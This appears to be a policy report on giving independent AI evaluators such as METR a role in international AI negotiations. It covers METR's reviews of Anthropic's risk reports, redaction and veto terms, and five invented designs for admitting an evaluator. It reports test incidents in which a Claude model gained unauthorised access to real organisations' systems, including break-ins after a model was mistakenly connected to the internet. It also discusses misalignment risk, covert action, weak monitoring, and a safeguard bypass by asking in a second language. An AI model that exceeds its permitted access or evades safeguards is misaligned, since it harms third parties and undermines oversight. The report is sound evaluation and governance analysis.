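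Outside AI negotiations, China has kept the Wikimedia Foundation out of WIPO and repeatedly held up applications for consultative status, which suggests that groups critical of its government would struggle to gain access. But at another summit in Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. A Chinese-led body might therefore admit evaluators who share tests while excluding those who publish unwelcome findings about Chinese systems.

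## Third-party AI evaluators and the network of government institutes

The published work of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, shows most clearly what independent evaluators could have added to leaders' meetings with AI executives. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). However, most of METR's detailed public reviews concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

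### What an evaluator can tell negotiators

Evaluators can report both what a model did in a test and what the test could not measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) described its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that every public model METR had tried had failed. But it sometimes misread complicated instructions, and in an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR thought the model probably could not run advanced research projects lasting several weeks without help.

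METR disclosed that the same tests were too easy to show the upper limit of what the model could do, and said it would need to develop harder ones. If a draft treaty placed extra duties on any model that passed a certain score, delegates would need to know whether the test could still tell very capable models apart. A developer whose model fell under the threshold would have little reason to raise the problem.

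Evaluators can also judge a safety case, which is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. A delegate told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not have known about the problems with the argument.

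Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. In August 2026, Anthropic staff collecting test transcripts for METR found a set that an earlier search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a case of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test, in addition to the three cases Anthropic had already disclosed.

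Government institutes can learn much of this too. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the most capable models before release, according to *USA*, a written question and answer in the British Parliament (Reed and Elmore, 2026). But the British government has its own negotiating position and may want to stay on good terms with the developers. An independent evaluator can publish a finding that is awkward for both the government and the developers, if its terms of access allow it.

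### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Those terms have varied a good deal, even for the same evaluator and developer. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since at least October 2025, when Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by AI models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

The August 2026 report was much larger, at 186 pages, and in it Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the case as a series of claims, which an evaluator can accept or reject separately. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly,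 that severe misalignment running through a whole model is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their basis for the conclusion is much less reassuring than Anthropic's, because developers keep making their models more capable.

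#### What METR saw and the public did not

METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples persuaded METR that the company's monitoring of its models, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but they did not change METR's overall conclusion about risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues still had narrow access. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based on the internal report alone. They were assessing Anthropic's account of its evidence, so they might not have noticed if that account had omitted something important.

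Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments and left its conclusions unchanged. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an unflattering review be published. A veto right is still a problem, because the public may never learn that a developer has used it. If developers block only the worst reviews, the published ones will make the industry look safer than it is.

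#### More access and less evidence

Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced new terms. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access much like an employee's, and the company cannot veto what they publish. It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

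In November METR published a more ambitious study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The table compares it with the October review, using the terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| | Misalignment, October 2026 | Research speed, November 2026 |
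|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The private risk report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto, and redaction of any part | Redaction of anything not already public |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR had found most informative |
| METR's view of the risk | Probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

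METR saw far more evidence in November but could show readers a smaller share of it. It was free to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This helps readers see where the gaps are, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. METR said that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

The August report shows how the public version of a document can omit useful information. In public, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In private, it estimated a speedup of just under two times and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly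 two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but did not tell readers how close that estimate was to two.

Britain's Parliament has run into the same limits. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic in November for METR's unredacted study. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, explained that the missing material could help other developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this justified keeping the material from the public but not from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

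Both sides have a point. Governments worried about the pace of AI development would not want one company's methods to speed up the others. But if the parliament of a friendly country has to ask the developer for the evidence, diplomats from countries with no such relationship can expect even less access. An evaluator at a negotiation could give its conclusions and say it had seen good evidence for them, but delegates would have to decide whether to trust it.

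### The Network of government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, usually called the Network, is the international body whose work is closest to METR's. It dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The United Kingdom coordinates the Network's work in 2026.

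Members of the Network have run joint exercises, testing the same model and comparing results. In the first, in 2024, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1. They found that apparently minor differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises covered models' performance in different languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The seismologists' trials for the nuclear test ban included both superpowers, but the Network does not include China. Its members can work out how to compare results, but not whether the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would accept each other's.

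The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it announced a new name and a narrower focus on the science of evaluation around its San Diego meeting that month. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the change as strengthening that science. The change could help third-party evaluators, because bodies that deal with technology have tended to be more open to outsiders than those that deal with security. It also moves the Network further from the question of what governments should do when a test has worrying results.

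#### Guidance for evaluators

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. The members wrote it for third-party evaluators, whom they call "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". It covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers.

Under the guidance, evaluators should define exactly what they want to measure before choosing a test, and check that the test measures it. They should avoid tests on which all the best models already score highly, a milder version of the problem METR had with Mythos 5. They should also consider whether a model saw the questions during training, and compare automated scores with human judgements on a sample of answers. Much of the guidance concerns elicitation, which means finding the prompts and settings that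 bring out a model's full abilities. An evaluator who does this badly may report that a model cannot do something when it can.

The members left out a great deal:

| Outside the guidance | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Building new tests | Writing tasks rather than using existing ones |
| Interpreting results | Deciding what a score means |
| Safeguard testing, or red-teaming | Attacking a system to find its weaknesses |
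| Tests of AI agents | Long tasks in which a model uses tools |
| Expert capability assessment | Specialists judging whether a model can do professional work |
| Propensity tests | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way |
| Human uplift studies | How much a model helps a person do something, compared with, say, an internet search |
| Open-world evaluations | A new field that uses long, realistic tasks |

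Most of METR's work for Anthropic falls under these headings. A test of whether a model will deceive its developer is a propensity test, and a review of a safety case is largely a matter of interpretation. The guidance is more useful to a newcomer running published tests, who seems to be its intended reader. According to the guidance, later work may cover the other subjects, and agents are next on the list.

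#### Evaluators' standing in the Network

The members say they developed the guidance from their own work. Evaluators have been called crucial, but they did not co-author it. They have influenced it at least through their research, since it refers readers to METR's published protocol for testing agents. It is unclear whether any of them commented on drafts.

Third-party evaluators' standing at the network's meetings is also informal. When members met in San Diego alongside a large machine learning conference, the programme included technical workshops and exchanges with researchers and industry. UK AISI's description of the meeting does not mention civil society. In discussions with the AI industry, participants disagreed about whether evaluators should have standard templates for their reports and how flexible these should be. Companies therefore seem to have had a say in how others might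 report on their products, although "industry" may have included some firms that test them.

At the next of these conference-side meetings, in Seoul in July 2026, the Network gathered "alongside industry leaders and civil society organisations", according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That account describes members discussing the science and agreeing on further guidance. The industry and civil society participants may have said a good deal, but the account doesn't record them taking part in the decisions.

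No published rule appears to give evaluators a seat in the network or a right to see drafts, so members can invite them to one meeting and leave them out of the next. Tallberg and colleagues' index offers a rough measure of this access. If Seoul counts as a separate meeting for outsiders (depth 2), open to a select group (range 1), by invitation (0.5) and at officials' discretion (0.5), the score is (2 + 1) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The average body scored 0.8 in 2010.

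Informality helps evaluators because no state has a formal right to object to them, and a for-profit firm can attend as easily as a charity. The arrangement works because ten friendly governments want roughly the same experts to attend. It would be a poor model for a body whose members wanted to exclude each other's experts.

### Obstacles to a formal role

#### Money and personal ties

Any rule giving evaluators a place would have to determine which are independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should own no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also lists as an evaluator, is a harder case because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic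 and sells services that use Claude.

Evaluators can depend on AI companies in ways other than payment. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted.

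The last objection is the hardest to answer. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto, but the company did so voluntarily and could presumably change the terms again. The concern about social ties is fair, though excluding people with such ties would rule out many of those who understand these systems, since the field is small and they tend to know one another. METR has also publicly told Anthropic twice in one year that the company's evidence was inadequate, which makes it hard to believe that friendship has silenced it. Friendship could still affect which questions METR's staff think to ask, and nobody outside could detect that from its reviews.

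#### Secrets and dangerous details

An evaluator that works with several developers holds confidential information about all of them, which makes it an attractive target for spies and criminals. METR (2026) reported two security incidents in the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that staff had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A non-profit may struggle to protect itself against a determined state, and developers could reasonably cite that risk when they limit what evaluators see.

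Some test details are dangerous to publish. A full report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon, for example, might contain the questions that worked. Canada's institute, in a paper that UK AISI summarises, argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold such material, along with techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Developers could also train models on any test questions that became public, which would make the scores mean little. An evaluator could therefore describe its methods only in outline at a meeting of all UN members, and states that already distrusted it could reasonably ask how they were supposed to check its results.

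Tests can also do harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a model that UK AISI was testing took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic separately disclosed four break-ins, all of which happened in tests built by a single outside partner. The partner had told the model it was in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Skilled evaluators are not always careful, so an international body that admitted them might want to know about their safety record as well as their skill.

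#### Geography and governments

Kenya is the Network's only member that is not a rich country, and its only member in Africa. The evaluators that Anthropic names are also based in rich countries. METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, are American, and Accenture is a multinational with its headquarters in Dublin. The companies that make the strongest models are American too, so evaluators have reason to be close to them. A delegate from Indonesia or Brazil might still wonder whether these organisations would test a model in the languages and conditions that matter there. The Network's members accept that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures, and recommend that tests take account of this.

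Many evaluators also have reason to work closely with particular governments. Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluation follows a White House accord on "super intelligence", in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reed and Elmore record that Britain's institute intends to publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. China or Russia could easily describe an evaluator that owes its access to an American accord and follows British-led standards as part of a Western effort, even if its work is excellent. In the UN's cybersecurity talks, states on both sides blocked one another's experts because of links of this kind.

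### Standards for independence and access

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, independence and transparency. A small evaluator can cite the standard when a developer offers poor terms, but cannot use it to force the developer to accept better ones.

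The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, works on standards for auditing but does not carry out audits. In January 2026 it proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is a short audit with limited access, close to what most evaluators do now. At the highest, auditors would check a developer continuously, using methods that should work even if the developer tried to deceive them. AVERI intends that level for agreements between countries. By this measure, METR's October review of a single document fell far short of what a treaty would need, while the work of METR staff inside Anthropic is somewhat closer.

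Some researchers doubt that the field is ready for audits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor checks a claim against a standard, and here neither is precise enough. Cotra would rather have developers publish the evidence so that many people can debate it. If she is right, giving one or two trusted evaluators full private access is a poor substitute for publication, and the November redactions are more damaging than Anthropic acknowledged in its letter. Her argument is weaker for well-defined questions, such as whether a model can complete a particular hacking task, where evaluators can repeat one another's tests.

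Access and independence do not make an evaluator competent, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch. EconoTimes reports her view that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation. None of these standards yet includes anything like the chemical weapons laboratories' regular proficiency tests.

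### Where law requires outside evaluation

In a few places, outside evaluation no longer depends entirely on the developer's goodwill. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to meet them. Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and failed to find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators. The code also requires tests to be valid and reproducible, as the Network's guidance notes.

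Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first American state law to require such audits.

These rules could give evaluators steadier work and make them less dependent on developers' consent. They could also increase how much money evaluators receive from the developers they assess, unless someone else pays. The rules apply only between a developer, its evaluator and one regulator, so an auditor could spend a year inside a company under Illinois law and still have no right to present its findings at an international meeting.

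## Ways of admitting AI evaluators, compared

Most published plans for international AI institutions would not give independent auditors a right to present their findings. They leave testing to developers, national regulators or the institution's own inspectors. The few that allow outside testers differ on who should choose them.

### What published proposals offer evaluators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme modelled on aviation and shipping. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country's regulator applied agreed standards. Certified countries could refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, which would give every government a commercial reason to comply. A developer would notify its national regulator before building an advanced model,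 and either the firm or a third party would assess the risks. National rules would presumably settle who chose the third party. The organisation's board would also include people from technical and civil society groups. They would have oversight powers that UN observers lack, but they would not test models.

The comparison with aviation has remained popular. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points to the same bodies because they monitor whether countries adopt and enforce good rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also describes their audits, but warns that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

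Other proposals draw on arms control and give outside evaluators a smaller role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose own auditors might eventually run tests in developers' data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs and send inspectors to monitor AI chips. A council of member states would appoint the director-general, and any council member could veto the technical body's decisions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. It does not list independent testing organisations among the measures, but it focuses on controlling chips and leaves institutional design aside.

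Research on verifying AI agreements mostly leaves open who would do the checking. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct verification, by another state or an international institution, from indirect verification through a domestic body such as an AI safety institute. States doing the checking would prefer direct verification because it gives them better information, while states being checked would prefer indirect verification because it protects their secrets.

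*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking compliance. Three rely on chips or devices attached to them, and the other three on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. None is evaluation by an outside party, but the paper identifies a problem that outside evaluators could help with. States might prove that a model scored below an agreed limit on a test without knowing whether the test measured the danger they were worried about. Negotiators would need evaluators' advice on this while they were still writing the rule.

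Two proposals give private testers a formal role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would accept audits by private third parties as well as by developers and public bodies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that one body decide which organisations are competent in which field, and that a separately governed fund select them, assign them to cases and pay them. The paper discusses American state laws and federal bills, but an international body could copy the arrangement.

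### One invented finding under five sets of rules

An invented case helps compare the ways an international body could admit evaluators. Plover is a non-profit evaluator in state A that gets 30% of its income from a developer there. It tests a model that a company in state B has released to the public. B's government has certified that the model refuses to help plan attacks on power grids, but when Plover asks in a second language, the model helps in 40 of 100 attempts.

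An international AI body is negotiating a treaty under which members would accept one another's safety certificates. Plover wants to warn the negotiators that B's certificate is unreliable, and B wants to keep Plover out. B's one fair argument is that Plover's funder competes with B's company.

| Design | Who can stop Plover | At what stage | What negotiators would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer status that one state can block | B, or any other member | Application | Nothing in the meeting |
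| Observer status with written reasons and a majority override | B, unless a majority overrules it | Vote on the objection | B's reasons, and a short statement from Plover if it wins |
| Roster open to any organisation that passes a competence test | The examiners | Before the talks, or at the next test | A finding from a tester with a published record |
| Entry through a national institute or delegation | A's government | Before the meeting | A's version of the finding, in A's name |
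| Right to submit findings that the body must answer | Nobody, if the submission is complete | Not applicable | The finding, B's response and the body's answer |

### One state can block

Under the first design, B objects and need not say why. Delegates might still find Plover's report online, but Plover could not correct B's account of it in the meeting. Plover's best hope would be to keep quiet about the dangerous fault it had found for months, until it had secured accreditation that lasted several years, as in the UN cybersecurity talks.

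When a single objection can block an applicant, even rare objections add up. Suppose each of the UN's 193 member states independently objects to an applicant with the same probability *p*. The applicant gets in only if no state objects, so its chance of admission is (1 − *p*)¹⁹³.

| Chance that each state objects | Calculation | Share of applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99¹⁹³ | 14% |
| 0.4% | 0.996¹⁹³ | 46% |
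| 0.1% | 0.999¹⁹³ | 82% |

The middle row happens to match the 2026 cybersecurity talks, where states admitted 42 of 92 applicants on the larger count. But if every state had objected independently at the rate in that row, about 60 would have objected to at least one applicant. Only eight did, and Russia alone objected to 43 applicants.

In practice, objections are not independent. A government tends to object to organisations that criticise it or work for its rivals. Its allies may object to the same ones, and its rivals may retaliate. The average rate of objection is therefore a poor guide to how many applicants will get in. If two of the 193 states objected to every applicant and the rest to none, the average chance of an objection would still be about 1%, but no applicant would get in. If all 193 states objected to the same 1% of applicants, the average would again be 1%, but 99% of applicants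 would get in.

The average matters even less to Plover, because B is almost certain to object. Under this design, an evaluator that wants to attend does best by publishing nothing awkward about any member's AI systems, even though negotiators need those findings most.

The design's main attraction is that no state has to sit with an organisation it considers hostile, which may keep reluctant governments in the talks. It also protects a state that spots a front organisation when other governments are not paying attention. But if B had good evidence that Plover was a front, it could share the evidence and ask the others to act.

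### Written reasons and a majority vote

Under the second design, B has to put its case in writing, and it would probably cite Plover's funding from a competitor of B's company. Plover could publish the contract and show that the funder had no say in the test. Other governments could then vote on whether the answer was good enough. Canada and Chile proposed a last-resort vote of this kind for the cybersecurity talks.

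The joint statement that Interface published in support of their proposal also called for rules to help evaluators once they were admitted. Outside organisations would speak, remotely if they wished, after states under each agenda item rather than in one session a week. Plover could then speak when delegates reached the clause on certificates. The statement also called for blocked organisations and the public to be told who had objected, because the draft rules would have told only member states.

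Whether an override requires a majority of those voting or of all members matters a great deal. ECOSOC overruled its Committee on NGOs in December 2022 with 24 votes in favour, a majority of those voting but less than half of the Council's 54 members. The General Assembly kept its final say over a youth meeting in 2025 with 76 votes, also less than half of its membership. If the override required a majority of all members, B could win by persuading enough governments to abstain, which is much easier than persuading them to vote against an evaluator.

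A vote also measures an evaluator's political support rather than its accuracy. Plover would need state A to campaign for it, and an equally good evaluator from a country with few allies might lose. Governments that owed B a favour could accept its argument about funding without looking at the test. B would still have to defend its position in public, and it might decide that doing so would draw more attention to the finding than Plover's attendance would.

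### A competence test

The third design resembles the system for chemical weapons laboratories, which must keep passing tests to receive real samples. Any evaluator that passed could join a roster and would then have a right to brief negotiators in its field. B could not remove Plover for embarrassing it, but it could ask another evaluator on the roster to repeat the test. That would be a reasonable request, and easy to meet because the model is public.

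Governments would instead compete over who wrote the test and who marked it. B might try to get its own officials appointed as examiners, or argue for a test that Plover would fail. Existing networks might make this harder. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points to two international accreditation networks, IAF and ILAC, that help countries recognise one another's certifiers, but says they must be extended to AI. Examiners from outside the AI body would be less exposed to its politics, though they would have to learn to judge AI tests.

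A demanding admission test would probably favour evaluators from rich countries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced models, and places the specialised organisations in the United States and Britain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects. Eight could be compared with AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, and none of those documented that it had met all the minimum conditions, although the paper adds that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

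Money for computers would solve only part of this problem. One of the twelve projects analysed ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Even so, researchers in Europe designed the study and did the analysis, while African staff supplied the images. Adan and colleagues conclude that African evaluators need control over what they test and how, as well as equipment.

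A roster without them could also miss faults. In a 2025 exercise by the Network of government institutes, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A team that worked only in English would not have made Plover's finding. The body could reduce the problem by testing competence field by field. A team in Nairobi could then qualify to test models in Kiswahili without also proving it could assess biological weapons risks.

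### National institutes and delegations

Under the fourth design, Plover takes its finding to A's AI institute or asks for a place on A's delegation. B has no say in either. But A's government might be negotiating a trade agreement with B and prefer not to raise the matter. Plover could not appeal, and other delegates might never learn of the finding.

If A did present the finding, other governments would at least have to take it seriously as a state's position, but they might still discount it. B could say that A was attacking a foreign competitor of A's own developer, and Plover's independence would count for less if A's diplomats presented its evidence.

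This design suits sensitive subjects better than the others. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, cites nine case studies of auditing in other industries. Governments, or private auditors they appointed, tended to play a larger part where risks were high and information was sensitive. A national institute can give its staff security clearance and let them use classified data, for example on dangerous pathogens. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against overstating this advantage, because much work on biological risks needs no clearance.

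This route is limited by what the institute can test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that national institutes may be able to test in depth only models from their own jurisdiction. A's institute could repeat Plover's test on B's released model, but probably not on the next version before its release.

Some institutes also have little control over the tests they take part in. Adan and colleagues examined the Network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canada's institute running one either, so national income does not fully explain the difference. The records do not show whether either institute wanted a larger role.

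Many governments do not yet have a system that outside evaluators could use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of the 136 provisions it examined relied on self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party; some did both. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Until such laws pass, an evaluator in one of these countries may have no official to take its findings to.

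### A right to an answer

The fifth design gives an evaluator no seat but lets it file a finding with its evidence. The body must publish a reply within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. In that reply, the body could accept the finding, reject it with reasons, or specify what further evidence would settle the question. B would have time to respond, and negotiators would receive the whole exchange before they voted on the clause about certificates.

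*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a body for AI similar to the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which governments have accepted. It would read organisations' accounts of who controls their advanced systems and judge whether those accounts hold up. It would have no power to stop anyone, only "to make going ahead without an answer visible". It would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years, which shows how easily organisations might decline to answer when answering is voluntary, and a treaty could require them to answer.

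B's best chance to interfere would come when the body drafted its answer. If all member states had to agree on the wording, B could reduce the answer to a sentence thanking Plover for its contribution. A panel of experts serving in a personal capacity would be harder for one government to control. The panel would also need the power to have the test repeated, because otherwise it could only compare Plover's claims with B's.

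The number of submissions could be a bigger problem than B. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance received 1,532 before its first session. If an expert needed two working days to check and answer each one, the work would take about 14 people a full year. The body would need a filter, and each possible filter brings back a weakness of another design. Hearing only evaluators on a competence roster would favour rich countries. Requiring the support of one member state would favour evaluators with friendly governments. Requiring a repeatable test, with its results and settings, would exclude most general statements regardless of who sent them, but also some evaluators whose evidence a developer insists on keeping secret.

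Nobody has to change the treaty because of an answer, and a busy negotiator may not read it. But a delegate who already had doubts about the certificates could cite the answer in the drafting group, even if Plover could not enter the room.

### Keeping secrets

Publishing the wording that defeated the model's safeguards in Plover's test would help a real attacker. A rule that let evaluators submit findings could also let them put such details in a confidential annex that only a few officials would read.

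The IAEA has dealt with a comparable problem. Trager and colleagues describe how it began to consider intelligence from governments after secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq. It let only a few staff see the material, had them sign confidentiality agreements and kept its own ability to check what governments told it. An AI body could handle test prompts the same way, as long as it employed people able to repeat the test.

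Findings about unreleased models are harder to protect because the developer has more to lose. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides inspect before use. One side would supply information about its model and the other would supply its tests. Neither would see what the other supplied, and the computers would release only the result. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. An evaluator could contribute its tests to such a centre without sending anyone into a rival country's laboratory.

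The method works only for tests that run entirely as software, and it cannot by itself check a model that uses the internet. Some of its security problems have no publicly known solution. For questions that software cannot settle, Harack and colleagues suggest human assessors, who might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any state or major AI company. Few evaluation organisations could survive if their staff were under such a ban.

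Developers could also block a finding before any government could. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the agreements under which outside evaluators work inside AI companies. These should cover access, security, independence and legal protection, and give evaluators a way to request more access when they find something unexpected. If an agreement barred evaluators from talking to an international body, they could not report their findings to it even if it admitted them. The body's members could require developers in their countries to allow such disclosures.

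### Developers' money

Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators dependent on repeat business from AI companies have a reason to give favourable results. Plover instead has a reason to be harsh about B's model, because a harsh finding helps the developer that funds Plover. A company that could not get a seat at the talks might exploit this by funding several evaluators, each with its own right to speak, and encouraging them to study its competitors.

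None of the five designs solves this problem alone. A single objection could keep Plover out without anyone examining whether the money had affected its work. A competence test would not help, since a biased evaluator can be skilled. Entry through A's institute would hide the conflict from other delegates unless A disclosed it, and A might share the funder's interest in damaging a foreign competitor. A ban on all industry money, like the one in the tobacco treaty, would have removed the conflict but also kept a correct finding from the negotiators.

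*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a separate fund, which would help more because developers would no longer choose or pay their testers. The fund could give B's model to an evaluator with no ties to B's competitors, but there are so few evaluators that a competent one without such ties might be hard to find. In Plover's case, the quickest remedy would be for someone with different funding to repeat the 100 attempts. If the model gave the same help again, it would hardly matter who had paid for the first test.

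### States that leave or move the talks

If the body overruled B too often, B might leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states are less likely to join an agreement, and more likely to break it, if it takes too much control away from them. He applies this to expert councils. A government may hesitate to sign a treaty that lets such a council decide when restrictions end, because it may disagree with the council about the risks of AI. Evaluators would threaten governments' control less if governments had to hear or answer their findings but could still reject them.

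Leaving a treaty can also be quick. Finke recommends that a treaty limiting AI should let members withdraw after four months' notice, partly because a company has built a large data centre in about that time. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, roughly seven in ten required longer notice. If the certificate treaty had such a clause, B could give notice in January, when Plover filed its finding, and leave by May. A body that met each July would never discuss the finding while B was a member. A longer notice period would allow time to respond to the finding, but it might discourage cautious governments from joining.

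B could also stay a member but handle important matters elsewhere. Trager and colleagues expect that states unwilling to share advanced technical knowledge may set up their own standards and monitoring bodies. The United States already runs its own assessments of other countries' aviation safety alongside the international ones. In AI, governments have several alternatives to a UN body, including the Network, the planned Chinese-led organisation and direct talks between Washington and Beijing. Evaluators have no established right to take part in any of these.

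There is little evidence that admitting an unwelcome observer has driven a state out. China and India protested when ECOSOC overruled the Committee on NGOs in 2023, and both still sit on the Committee. But an observer's consultative status harms a government much less than a finding that could shut its companies out of foreign markets. The Council of Europe's experience with the United States also suggests that giving way to a powerful state does not guarantee that it will stay.

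The import restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose would discourage B from leaving, because its companies would lose customers in every certified country. They would work less well against the largest economies. If the scheme required its members to impose the restrictions, the departure of a few major markets could lead other members to abandon the restrictions too. A body that included the United States and China would therefore have more reason to worry about losing either of them than B, and both are home to companies whose models evaluators would most want to test.
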